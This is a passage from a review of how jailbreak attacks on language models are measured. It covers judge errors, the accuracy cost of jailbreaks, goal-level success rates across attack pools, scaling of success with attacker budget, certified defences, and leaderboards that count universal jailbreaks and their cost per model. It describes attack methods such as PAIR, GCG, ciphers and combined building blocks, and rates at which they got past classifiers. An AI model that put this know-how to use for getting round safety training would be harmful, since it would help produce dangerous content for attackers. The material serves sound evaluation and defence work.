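The judge based on Llama Guard, a safety filter, counted no reply as a successful jailbreak and was still 77.9% accurate, because most of the replies were failures. JailMeter's result is impressive, but the team that built it also defined success and labelled the replies, and some of the other judges use different definitions. All the replies came from a single model.

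Huang and colleagues then used a smaller version of JailMeter to re-score 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. Attacks that restate, split up or repeatedly revise the request often did much worse than their original papers had reported. The prompts had drifted from the original goal, so the model answered them but no longer gave the attacker what he originally wanted.

The StrongREJECT rubric missed about three-quarters of the successes in this test, yet persuasion got full marks on Vicuna under the same instructions. Scores seem to depend heavily on which model applies the rubric. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) measured this directly in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, running four attacks on Qwen2-7B with three judging models. Depending on the judging model, persuasive prompts scored 52%, 6% or 14% with the StrongREJECT rubric, and 0%, 2% or 64% when the judge only had to say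 whether the reply complied. With the rubric, persuasion ranked second of the four attacks under one judging model and last under the other two. The judging model could also influence the search for a successful prompt, so each figure comes from a separate run of the attack.

Davis and colleagues propose a different kind of test. A model reads only the reply and writes the request that the reply appears to answer. Another call to the model produces five decoys, requests that resemble the original goal but ask for something else. The judge compares the reconstructed request with each decoy in turn and decides which of the two, if either, matches the goal. The reply counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

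With this method, persuasive prompts scored 34%, 18% and 34% under the three judging models. All three models gave the same ranking, with PAIR first, followed by two relatives of GCG and then persuasion. The method rarely counts a refusal as a success, but it often misses genuine answers that don't reveal enough of the request, so its success rates are probably too low. The matching rankings are still some evidence that a more constrained judging task can make a ranking stable.

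Harmless text around a harmful answer can also mislead a judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) added one refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. This reversed the verdicts of three model judges 39% to 88% of the time. An attack that tends to produce such sentences would rank lower than one that obtains the same harmful content without them.

Having several judges vote does not reliably solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels, probably because the judges share weaknesses.

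Although these studies used different models, attacks and judges, much of the difficulty in judging came from replies that comply in tone without fully answering the goal. Such replies came from translation in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, obfuscation in the seven-model study, Crescendo in the study by Wang and colleagues, and rewrites that drifted from the goal in the study by Huang and colleagues. When an attack produces mostly partial answers, its success rate depends heavily on how complete an answer the judge requires.

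### What is a success worth?

A judge can correctly decide that a model answered without establishing whether the answer is right. Checking instructions for a weapon, for example, takes expertise. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were still correct.

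They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost:

tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy

Base accuracy is the model's score before it learned to refuse questions on the subject. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered under attack, so refusals do not raise the jailbreak tax.

The tax on accuracy varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Under PAIR it lost about 91% of that accuracy, so only about 8% of the answers it gave were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning the model to undo the refusals each reduced its accuracy very little.

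An attack's success rate gave little indication of its tax. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90% of questions with a tax of 80%, and another gets answers to 30% with no tax. If base accuracy is 94%, the first yields correct answers to about 17% of all questions and the second to 28%. A ranking by success rate would put the first attack higher, even though the second is more useful to anyone who needs correct answers.

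One objection is that real models refuse for different reasons from a model told to refuse arithmetic. To address this, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused these problems without any special training. PAIR and a related attack called TAP got answers to more than 99% of them, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

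Some of the loss under PAIR may come from altered questions rather than reduced ability. PAIR uses a helper model to rewrite the prompt, and although the researchers told it to leave the question alone, some rewrites may have changed or obscured it. The result is the same for the attacker, but a more capable target model would not fix a question that has changed.

This may help explain why later results differ. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not have a lower tax, while Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models lost much less. The 28 jailbreaks in Zhu's study did not include PAIR or TAP. All used fixed templates, some with a cipher, so no helper model could alter the question. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and reported the best, as a determined attacker might.

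Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and the weaker models often failed because they could not decode the message. Attacks based on role-play or injected instructions reduced the performance of every model above Haiku 4.5 by only a few per cent. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Davies and colleagues' automated search, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2% at its highest reasoning setting. It got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time on the three models they protected.

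The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on difficult science questions and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test on longer biology tasks, where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had to use tools and delegate work, nine jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Part of that loss came from attacks that were designed for single questions and awkwardly adapted to longer tasks, and an attacker could probably adapt them better.

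Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless biology questions, and most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The results therefore show how much of its ability a model keeps if an attack gets through, not how often attacks get through.

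## What would it mean to measure security by the attacker's goal?

Someone who wants a language model to write malware usually doesn't care whether a persuasive argument or a forged special token gets it to comply. Measuring security by the attacker's goal therefore means counting that goal as reached if any permitted attack succeeds within a stated budget. Researchers sometimes call such a measure attack-agnostic.

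### The formula and its bounds

Take a list of n goals and a pool A of permitted attacks. Let s(a, g, B) be 1 if attack a reaches goal g at a cost of at most B, and 0 if it doesn't. The goal-level success rate is

R(B) = (1/n) Σ max s(a, g, B)

where the sum runs over the goals and the maximum over the attacks in A. The maximum for a goal is 1 as soon as one attack works, so R(B) is the share of goals in the union of everything the attacks reached.

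The success rates of separate attack families do not determine R(B), because they leave out which goals each family reached. If three families have success rates S₁, S₂ and S₃, each measured with budget B, then

max(S₁, S₂, S₃) ≤ R(B) ≤ min(1, S₁ + S₂ + S₃)

The union is lowest when the best family reaches every goal the others reach, and it equals the sum when no two families reach the same goal.

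Suppose a researcher tests three jailbreak families on two models with 100 goals. On model A, all three families achieve the same 30 goals. On model B, each achieves a different 20, with no overlap.

| | Each family's rate | Average rate | Goal-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Model B is more secure by the average, but model A is much more secure by the goal-level rate. The average measures how often an attacker succeeds if they pick one family at random and give up when it fails, while the goal-level rate measures how often they succeed if they try all three.

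The formula assumes an attacker who knows in advance which attack will work on each goal. A real attacker may use B on one family, fail, and use B again on the next, so trying all three takes more than B. Counting every failed attempt against the goal's budget is therefore more realistic. A permitted attack can then be a whole plan, such as ten persuasive prompts followed by one many-shot prompt.

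### Variants of a single attack

The same problem arises within one attack, because most attacks have settings that someone has to choose. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, point out that papers often publish success rates for several settings without showing which goals each setting reached, so readers cannot work out the union. They propose publishing two more figures next to the best success rate. Union coverage is the share of goals that at least one tested variant reached. Variant sensitivity measures how far the best variant is from a typical one:

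variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Sensitivity is 0 if all variants do equally well, and close to 1 if one variant is far better than the rest. An attack with a best rate of 80% and a sensitivity of 0.8 has a mean rate of 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2 has a mean rate of 40%.

Maple and colleagues tested PAIR, the attack in which a helper model keeps revising the prompt, on 100 HarmBench goals. They used the three templates that PAIR's developers released for instructing the helper, with one, two or three rounds of revision, which makes nine variants. These are the success rates on Mistral-7B:

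| Template | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| Any of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best variant reached 69% of the goals, the mean over all nine variants was 39.7%, and union coverage was 88%. Variant sensitivity was 0.425. In the one-round column, union coverage was 48%, within the range of 24% to 60% that the three separate rates allowed.

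PAIR has templates that use role-play, logical appeal and authority endorsement. Zeng and colleagues class the last two as persuasion techniques, so PAIR belongs partly to the role-play family and partly to the persuasion family, depending on the template. We have to assign PAIR to one family if we compare families, but not if we measure whether attackers reach their goal.

The gap between 69% and 88% does not prove that the templates have different strengths, because using three templates also gives the attacker three tries. If each template's successes in the one-round column were independent of the others', at least one template would succeed on 1 − (0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76), or about 49%, of the goals, which is almost exactly what Maple and colleagues measured. The helper model writes different prompts each time, so running one template three times might also have reached more goals than running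 it once, but Maple and colleagues did not test this.

In their results, one round with each of the three templates reached 48% of the goals, while three rounds with the authority template reached 69%. Both approaches take three queries to the target per goal, so an attacker limited to three would have done better to keep revising one persuasive prompt. Reaching 88% would have taken up to nine queries.

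Variant sensitivity depends heavily on which variants a researcher includes. The 39.7% mean includes one-round variants, which an attacker who can run three rounds has little reason to use. Among the three-round variants alone, the mean is 59% and the sensitivity falls to 0.14. Adding variants that never work would raise the sensitivity again without changing what an attacker can do.

The other attack in the study was bijection learning, which uses example exchanges to teach the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tried 36 variants, combining six levels of letter substitution with six numbers of examples. On Mistral-7B, the best variant reached 81% of the goals and the average was 15.9%, but together the variants reached all 100 goals. Llama-3.1-8B was more resistant. The best variant reached 17% of the goals, and all the variants together reached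 43%. Testing only the best variant would have missed 26 of the 43 goals that the attack could reach on that model.

The best variant against Mistral-7B, as the paper defines it, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so it sends the request undisguised. Together, the six variants that do this reached 95 of the 100 goals. Maple and colleagues do not report how often the model complied with plain requests, so the 100% result may reflect Mistral-7B's weak refusals more than the strength of the code.

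They also consider the objection that the best success rate should be published because it represents what an attacker can actually do. They accept that this rate is useful but reply that it misses the goals only other variants can reach. The best rate matters more for an attacker looking for a universal jailbreak, who needs one variant that works on most goals. Union coverage better describes the chances of an attacker with a single goal, who can switch variants until one works.

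### Success as a function of budget

Suppose one model complies on the first try and another only on the tenth. With ten tries per goal, both have a success rate of 100%. Plotting R(B) against B would show the difference. The curve never falls, because an attacker with a larger budget can still do everything a smaller budget allows.

The attacker's budget can be measured in queries, hours, money or computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses computation. It borrows the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system, from computer security. Passing L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL arithmetic operations. For 300 tokens and a model with seven billion parameters, that is 4.2 trillion operations, or 4.2 TFLOPs. The paper adds up the operations used by the target, any helper model and the judge.

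The experiment used three attacks on 200 HarmBench goals, with at most ten steps per goal. The attacks were PAIR, GCG, which searches for token strings, and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight fixed ways of disguising or reframing a request. The table gives the average computation per goal, in TFLOPs, that each attack had used when it reached half of the goals.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
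|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GCG needed 20 times the resources to attack the 7B Qwen2.5 model as it did to attack the smallest one. But an attacker who can choose among the three attacks would use JailBroken, which needed only 2.8 times the resources. A developer who tested only GCG would greatly overestimate how much a larger size protects a model.

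The last two rows compare a model with a version that had extra safety training. Under PAIR, the two curves cross because the original model was more resistant at low budgets and the retrained one at higher budgets, so a test at a single budget could favour either. After ten steps, PAIR had reached 98% of goals on the original and 75% on the retrained model. GCG reached fewer goals on the original (36%) than on the retrained model (67%). JailBroken reached 86% on the original and 83% on the retrained model.

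Putting these rates into the bounds shows that someone who ran all three attacks would reach between 98% and 100% of the goals on the original model, and between 83% and 100% on the retrained one. The extra training might therefore have put anywhere from almost none to about a sixth of the goals out of reach. We would need the results for each goal, not just the published rates, to know how many.

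Researchers usually run GCG for hundreds of steps, so "not reached" means only that ten were not enough. The computation totals also don't quite fit the paper's formula, because one judging call of 1,800 tokens by the eight-billion-parameter judge would take about 29 TFLOPs, more than any JailBroken total in the table. The comparisons between attacks are probably more reliable than the totals. Computation also leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of losing an account, which may matter more in practice.

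The success curve for a single attack can level off. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on one open model and sent the resulting strings to another, Qwen3-8B, success rose quickly and then stopped at 15%, however many steps the search took. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses a curve of the same general shape to describe how success grows with an attacker's resources, and finds that attacks that rewrite prompts use those resources more efficiently than attacks based on optimisation. But the plateau applies only to one attack on one model, and an attacker who reaches it can switch methods, so the curve for achieving the attacker's goal by any method may keep rising.

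### Predicting success at larger budgets

Sending thousands of prompts for every goal is expensive, so researchers try to predict success at large budgets from smaller tests. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which tested random changes to the request, found that success after N tries roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ a N^(−b)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* used the first 1,000 to forecast the success rate at up to 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

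For any one goal, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as tries are added, so the slower power law across many goals is surprising. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to a few very hard goals. Suppose a single try has a 0.1 chance of success for half of the goals and a 0.001 chance for the other half. Ten tries would reach about 33% of all the goals, 100 tries about 55% and 1,000 tries about 82%. The first 100 tries reach almost all of the easy half, so later progress has to come from the hard half.

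Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of p near zero is also a power law. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than a power law. The attack reached every goal within the budget, so there were no extremely hard goals to slow the curve.

A forecast therefore depends most on the goals that a short test reaches least often. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in the usual method, which fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales. The points come from the same tries, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. The data may follow a power law only after more tries than the test included, or may not follow one at all.

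To illustrate the last fault, suppose the share of goals still unreached after N tries is

0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1

The first term dominates early and disappears quickly, while the second hardly shrinks. A power law drawn through the results at one and ten tries would predict that 1,000 tries reach 99.5% of the goals, but the true figure would be 94.9%. The forecast here makes the model look less secure than it is, but with other curves it can make the model look more secure.

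Kazdan and colleagues do better by estimating how p varies across goals and by spending more of the test's tries on the hardest ones. Feng and colleagues also estimate the distribution of p, and use it to extend a measured success rate from n tries to N:

predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

Here α depends on how many goals have a p close to zero. If an attack has reached 60% of goals after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000. It also gives the number of tries needed to reach a target success rate. For random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues predicted that 95% success would take 466 tries, and it took 484. They warn that the fitted values apply only to the chosen goals, attack, model and judge.

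Biroli disputes that α stays constant. In his tests the equivalent exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. He used results from up to 100 tries to predict how many goals would remain unreached after as many as 10,000. On the two models he compared, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from Feng and colleagues' method were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

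Researchers also disagree about what happens after very many attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the failure rate eventually falls exponentially when a strong attack is used against a weaker model. They suggest this happens because a strong attack has some chance of success on even the safest goals. Biroli thinks the faster fall may come from the length of the test list. After enough tries, only the hardest goal on the list remains, and the failure rate for a single goal always falls exponentially. In his data, the change came later when he used more goals, as this explanation predicts. But he tested random changes to the input, whereas Halder and colleagues used optimised strings, so each explanation could be right for its own case.

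The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. Biroli had two automated judges score the same replies. One marked 4.4% as unsafe, the other 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with only 14% of the first judge's unsafe verdicts but 79% of the second's. His method predicted the growth in success well under either judge, but the success rates differed greatly.

These forecasts all assume that tries are independent and that p stays fixed for each goal. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use earlier replies to write the next prompt. The forecasts therefore describe an attacker who repeats one method. Switching methods could raise p for a goal from almost zero to almost one.

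### Is the measure really attack-agnostic?

A goal-level measure doesn't depend on which attack succeeded, but someone still has to choose the pool of attacks to try. If the judge makes no mistakes, any finite pool gives only a lower bound on what attackers can do, just as a single attack does.

The choice of pool can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, a researcher who tested one family would reach 30% of goals on model A and 20% on model B, and would conclude that B was more secure. With two families, the rates would be 30% on A and 40% on B, and A would look more secure.

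Even when the attack methods in a pool are fixed, the results depend on the helper model that runs them. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports tests of more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An evaluator who kept the same helper for years would therefore measure new models as more secure even if their safety training had not improved. The budget also affects the results, as the PAIR test showed.

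One way to avoid choosing a pool is to run no attack at all. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed an attack-agnostic score of this kind for image classifiers, called CLEVER. It estimates the smallest change to a picture that would make the classifier mislabel it. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on that change, because a better attack might need a smaller one. A guarantee needs a lower bound, which they derive as

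lower bound = min (score of correct label − score of other label) / L

where the minimum is over all the other labels and L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two scores can change near the picture. If the gap is 6 and it can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change, then no change smaller than 3 units can alter the label.

The hard part is finding L. CLEVER measures the gradient at random points near the picture and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that this estimates a bound without proving it. Some classifiers have gradients that are close to zero almost everywhere but large in a few places. The random samples miss those places, so CLEVER overestimates the classifier's robustness. The same weakness caused gradient-based attacks to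 fail against the image defences that Athalye and colleagues later defeated.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) deals with part of this problem by approximating the gradient when a defence applies a transformation with no usable derivative to the picture. CLEVER can then assess more kinds of classifier, but the result is still an estimate.

Certified robustness offers a real guarantee, within limits. Most versions for language models use smoothing, in which software makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) states what a certificate has to prove:

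g(x′) ≥ τ for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ d

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is any altered version, and D measures the distance between them. The function g is the safety score averaged over the random copies, and τ is the lowest acceptable score. The guarantee covers every attack that stays within distance d, including attacks not yet invented.

That distance is usually the number of changed characters or tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to certify a model against changes to a limited number of tokens. In tests on Llama-3, the method also cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. But a persuasive prompt can replace nearly every word of the plain request, and a many-shot prompt can add tens of thousands of tokens, so both are likely to fall far outside any certified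 distance. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since changing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

Some certificates depend on known attacks. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success declines gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a probability that the jailbreak fails, based on how GCG and PAIR prompts behaved in tests. This is more realistic, but the guarantee now depends on future attacks behaving like those two.

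For language models, no existing method can show, without running attacks, that an attacker can't reach a harmful goal. A defender of goal-level measurement can reply that comparing models doesn't require a complete pool of attacks. If two models are tested with the same goals, attacks, budget and judge, the difference between their results measures how much better one withstands those attacks than the other. Researchers have long used AutoAttack to compare image classifiers this way.

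This reply is convincing as long as the claim is limited to the pool of attacks. "The same attacks" should mean the same search methods with the same budget, because a developer may have trained one of the models on a fixed list of prompts. Evaluators also need to replace attacks that have stopped working and run the new pool on older models, or results from different years will not be comparable. They can check whether a ranking depends on one family of attacks by removing each family in turn. In the example, model A stays ahead whichever of the three families is removed, but the order reverses when only one is left.

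## What do broad evaluations measure and find?

Broad evaluations run many kinds of attack. Some compare the attacks with each other, some measure how far a model's safety score falls under attack, and some estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak that works reliably. Recent evaluations have found large differences between models. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with the same attacks and found hundreds of reusable jailbreaks on two of them and none on the other two.

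### More than a success rate

Xu and colleagues built Security Cube, an evaluation framework with seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for automated judges. They used it to study 13 attacks, five defences and four judges. In their view, a success rate leaves out whether an attack works again when repeated (stability), whether it works on other models (transferability) and how it affects the model internally. They report that the fuller set of measures often contradicts conclusions drawn from success rates alone.

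An attack whose results vary between runs is not necessarily less dangerous than a stable one. Suppose two attacks each reach 60 of 100 goals per run, but one reaches the same 60 every time and the other reaches a random 60. After two runs, the stable attack has still reached 60 goals, while the unstable one has reached about 84. Someone who can retry would therefore get further with the unstable attack, though someone who wants a tool that works on demand would prefer the stable one.

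Transferability matters partly because an attacker can develop an attack on a downloaded model and then use it on a commercial model, whose company has few chances to notice the preparation.

The Security Cube survey lists 34 attacks in its table, including the persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues, but no special-token or few-shot attacks. Its threat model excludes prefilling. The survey puts each attack into one of seven classes according to its main mechanism, so it would have to classify a combined attack by only one of its techniques. An example is the few-shot search by Zheng and colleagues, which also inserted special tokens.

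This design is most useful to researchers choosing an attack to test with or a defence to build on. It profiles each method, so a buyer would still have to work out how secure a particular product is.

### The drop from ordinary safety

MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, starts from how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. They sent 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of harm to each model, and a judge model marked every reply as violating or non-violating. They then rewrote every prompt with each of a fixed set of attack tactics and had the same judge mark the new replies. The safety score is the share of non-violating replies, and the main result is the fall in that score:

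resilience gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

Across 39 open-weight text models, the average score fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, so the share of violating replies roughly doubled, from 20% to 40%. The average score for five models that also accept images fell from 83.25% to 57.98%, although that test used only two tactics.

MLCommons announced that none of the 39 text models had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. This is true of the percentages, but the benchmark also converts them into five grades, and on those four models stayed the same, 29 fell by one grade and six fell by two. Each grade depends on how a model's share of violating replies compares with a reference model's. Between half and one and a half times the reference share counts as "Good", and three times or more counts as "Poor", so a model can lose several percentage points without changing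 grade.

The published results don't show how the three families performed. MLCommons withheld the names of the tactics and models it tested. The paper's classification of attacks includes many-shot jailbreaking and harmful examples placed in the prompt, and it mentions false claims of authorisation. It also has a class for special triggers, but describes it in terms of code rather than template markers.

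The size of the gap depends on which tactics are in the set, because each one counts equally. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics lowered scores a great deal and one had almost no effect. Suppose ten tactics each lower a model's score by 20 points. Adding ten tactics that have no effect would halve the gap to 10 points, though the model would be as easy to attack as before. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics shrink the gap, and say that the score is not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. The benchmark records a result for every pair of prompt and tactic, so MLCommons could publish union coverage from the same data.

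The judge's errors are a more serious problem. Goel and colleagues tested it on 921 labelled items to which they had applied the attack tactics. It missed 17.1% of the violating replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the non-violating ones. They consider the judge too inaccurate for a finished benchmark but accurate enough to separate models into grades.

Those error rates can't also hold for the ordinary prompts. A judge that wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable replies would have reported at least that share of violations without any attack, but it reported only 20%. It therefore probably raises more false alarms when a prompt has been rewritten as an attack, and some of the 20-point gap may come from the judge instead of the models. Correcting the 40% violation rate under attack for the measured errors gives

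(0.40 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ 19%

This figure is rough, because the labelled replies may differ from those of the 39 models. But it shows that using one judge for both halves of a test does not guarantee a fair comparison.

In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons promised a version 1.0 for early 2026, with a more accurate judge and a public leaderboard. Version 0.7 followed in February 2026, and MLCommons (2026) describes it as a methodology, not a benchmark release. The accompanying paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), gives no scores for models because the researchers had not yet measured the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack and thought that publishing results without this would be misleading.

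The paper instead sets out a way to classify attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, assigning every prompt to exactly one category. This should make it easier to tell whether a model has improved or the mix of attacks has changed. The classification covers only single messages and leaves out attacks that rely mainly on social engineering, which probably excludes much of the persuasion family. That boundary may be hard to draw, since a false claim of authority could count as either persuasion or an attempt to override the model's rules.

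### Building jailbreaks from parts

FAR.AI tested proprietary models by name. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, took apart jailbreaks from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them into 67 building blocks:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example as part of a story or an unfinished document.
- 21 augmentations, which strengthen the attack without carrying the request. They include few-shot priming with invented exchanges and appeals to false authority.
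- 17 transformations, which encode or translate the text, or turn it into an image.
- Six follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply.

A complete attack has one core strategy and any number of augmentations, plus at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. More than 100 million combinations are possible, and Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of them. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500. In both sets, the attacks were spread roughly evenly across the 23 core strategies.

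Few-shot examples and persuasion therefore appear only as additions to larger attacks, and the leaderboard does not show how well either works alone. The researchers estimated how much each building block contributes by comparing the success rates of random combinations with and without it. But in their published chart of the strongest and weakest blocks, they replaced the names with numbers to avoid helping attackers.

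The few-shot component is also hard to interpret. The report describes it as invented turns in the conversation history, but also says each attack was a single user message. If so, the invented turns had imitation labels instead of genuine role markers. Ackerman and Panickssery found that this difference alone made a small model much more resistant to some few-shot attacks. The report does not mention forged template markers among the building blocks, and they would be difficult to use against proprietary models with secret templates.

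### Goals, judges and the three-stage filter

The 360 goals cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. For 180 of the goals, the harm lies in the technical information itself. Timm and colleagues wanted to avoid requests that become ordinary without their stated purpose, such as how to get a gun for a massacre. Two outside experts reviewed each of these technical requests. They disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with legitimate industrial ones. The other 180 goals are less technical and more openly harmful.

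The researchers first sent each request to each model ten times without an attack. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of its 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. A high success rate under attack therefore can't be explained by harmless goals or simple repetition.

GPT-5.4-mini rated how fully each reply complied and how relevant it was to the original goal, and checked the reply against a list of harmful details that a real answer would contain. A reply had to score at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and include at least half of the listed details. The relevance score guards against counting answers to a milder question, a common problem in persuasion tests.

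People labelled 600 replies to test this judge. It agreed with them on 89.0%, wrongly accepting 2.3% of the failures and missing 23.6% of the successes. These figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because reviewers rechecked only the replies on which it disagreed with the original labels, so they could not catch mistaken labels that matched its verdict. Before this review, the two error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

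Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 goals and four models would have been very expensive, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | 72 | 54 (75%) |

An attack that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The early stages probably discarded few good attacks, since an attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the first eight.

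The judge's missed successes make the final threshold stricter than it looks. If an attack truly works on a share a of the goals, the judge will on average report

0.764a + 0.023(1 − a)

For this to reach 75%, *a* must be about 98%. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so even an attack that worked on every goal would be expected to score only 67%.

This calculation assumes the judge is equally likely to miss any success, which can't be quite right. Ten of the expert's attacks passed the biology threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3. Strong attacks may produce fuller answers that the judge recognises more easily. Still, the published counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low, as Timm and colleagues say.

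### Two models with many jailbreaks, two with none

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one of the five domains. The last column is the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert attacks (of 500) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
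| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The expert mostly reused building blocks that tend to work and left out those that don't, without tailoring the attacks to any model.

The expert does not seem to have found new kinds of weakness. When the researchers ranked the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model by average success rate, the rankings for random and expert attacks were very similar (a correlation of 0.93). Random search may therefore be a low-effort way to find where a model is weak, even though it greatly understates how weak the model is.

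Newer models were not always more secure. Grok 4.5 had none of the biology jailbreaks that the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as its predecessor in each of the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks.

The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because 1,000 attacks are a tiny sample of 100 million. If a share p of all the combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them all in 1,000 random draws would be

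(1 − p)^1000

This is still 5% when p is 0.3%, so the random test alone cannot rule out 300,000 working combinations. The expert's 500 failed attacks make that many unlikely, since the same attacks succeeded very often on the other two models. But one person chose all 500, based on how well they had worked in general rather than how likely they were to beat these two defences.

### What it costs to find one

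FAR.AI calculated the figures of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 was weakest against cyber attacks by this measure, at $24 per jailbreak.

One drawback of an average is that a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Another is that it counts slightly different versions of one idea separately, so a model with one weakness can look as exposed as a model with ten.

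Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate. They imagined an attacker who takes random combinations one at a time and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 tries, enough to be fairly confident that the jailbreak is reliable, and stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is approximately

price per try × tries per combination × combinations tested before success

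The calculation raises the number of combinations if the successful ones are near-duplicates, because the attacker then has to find one particular idea.

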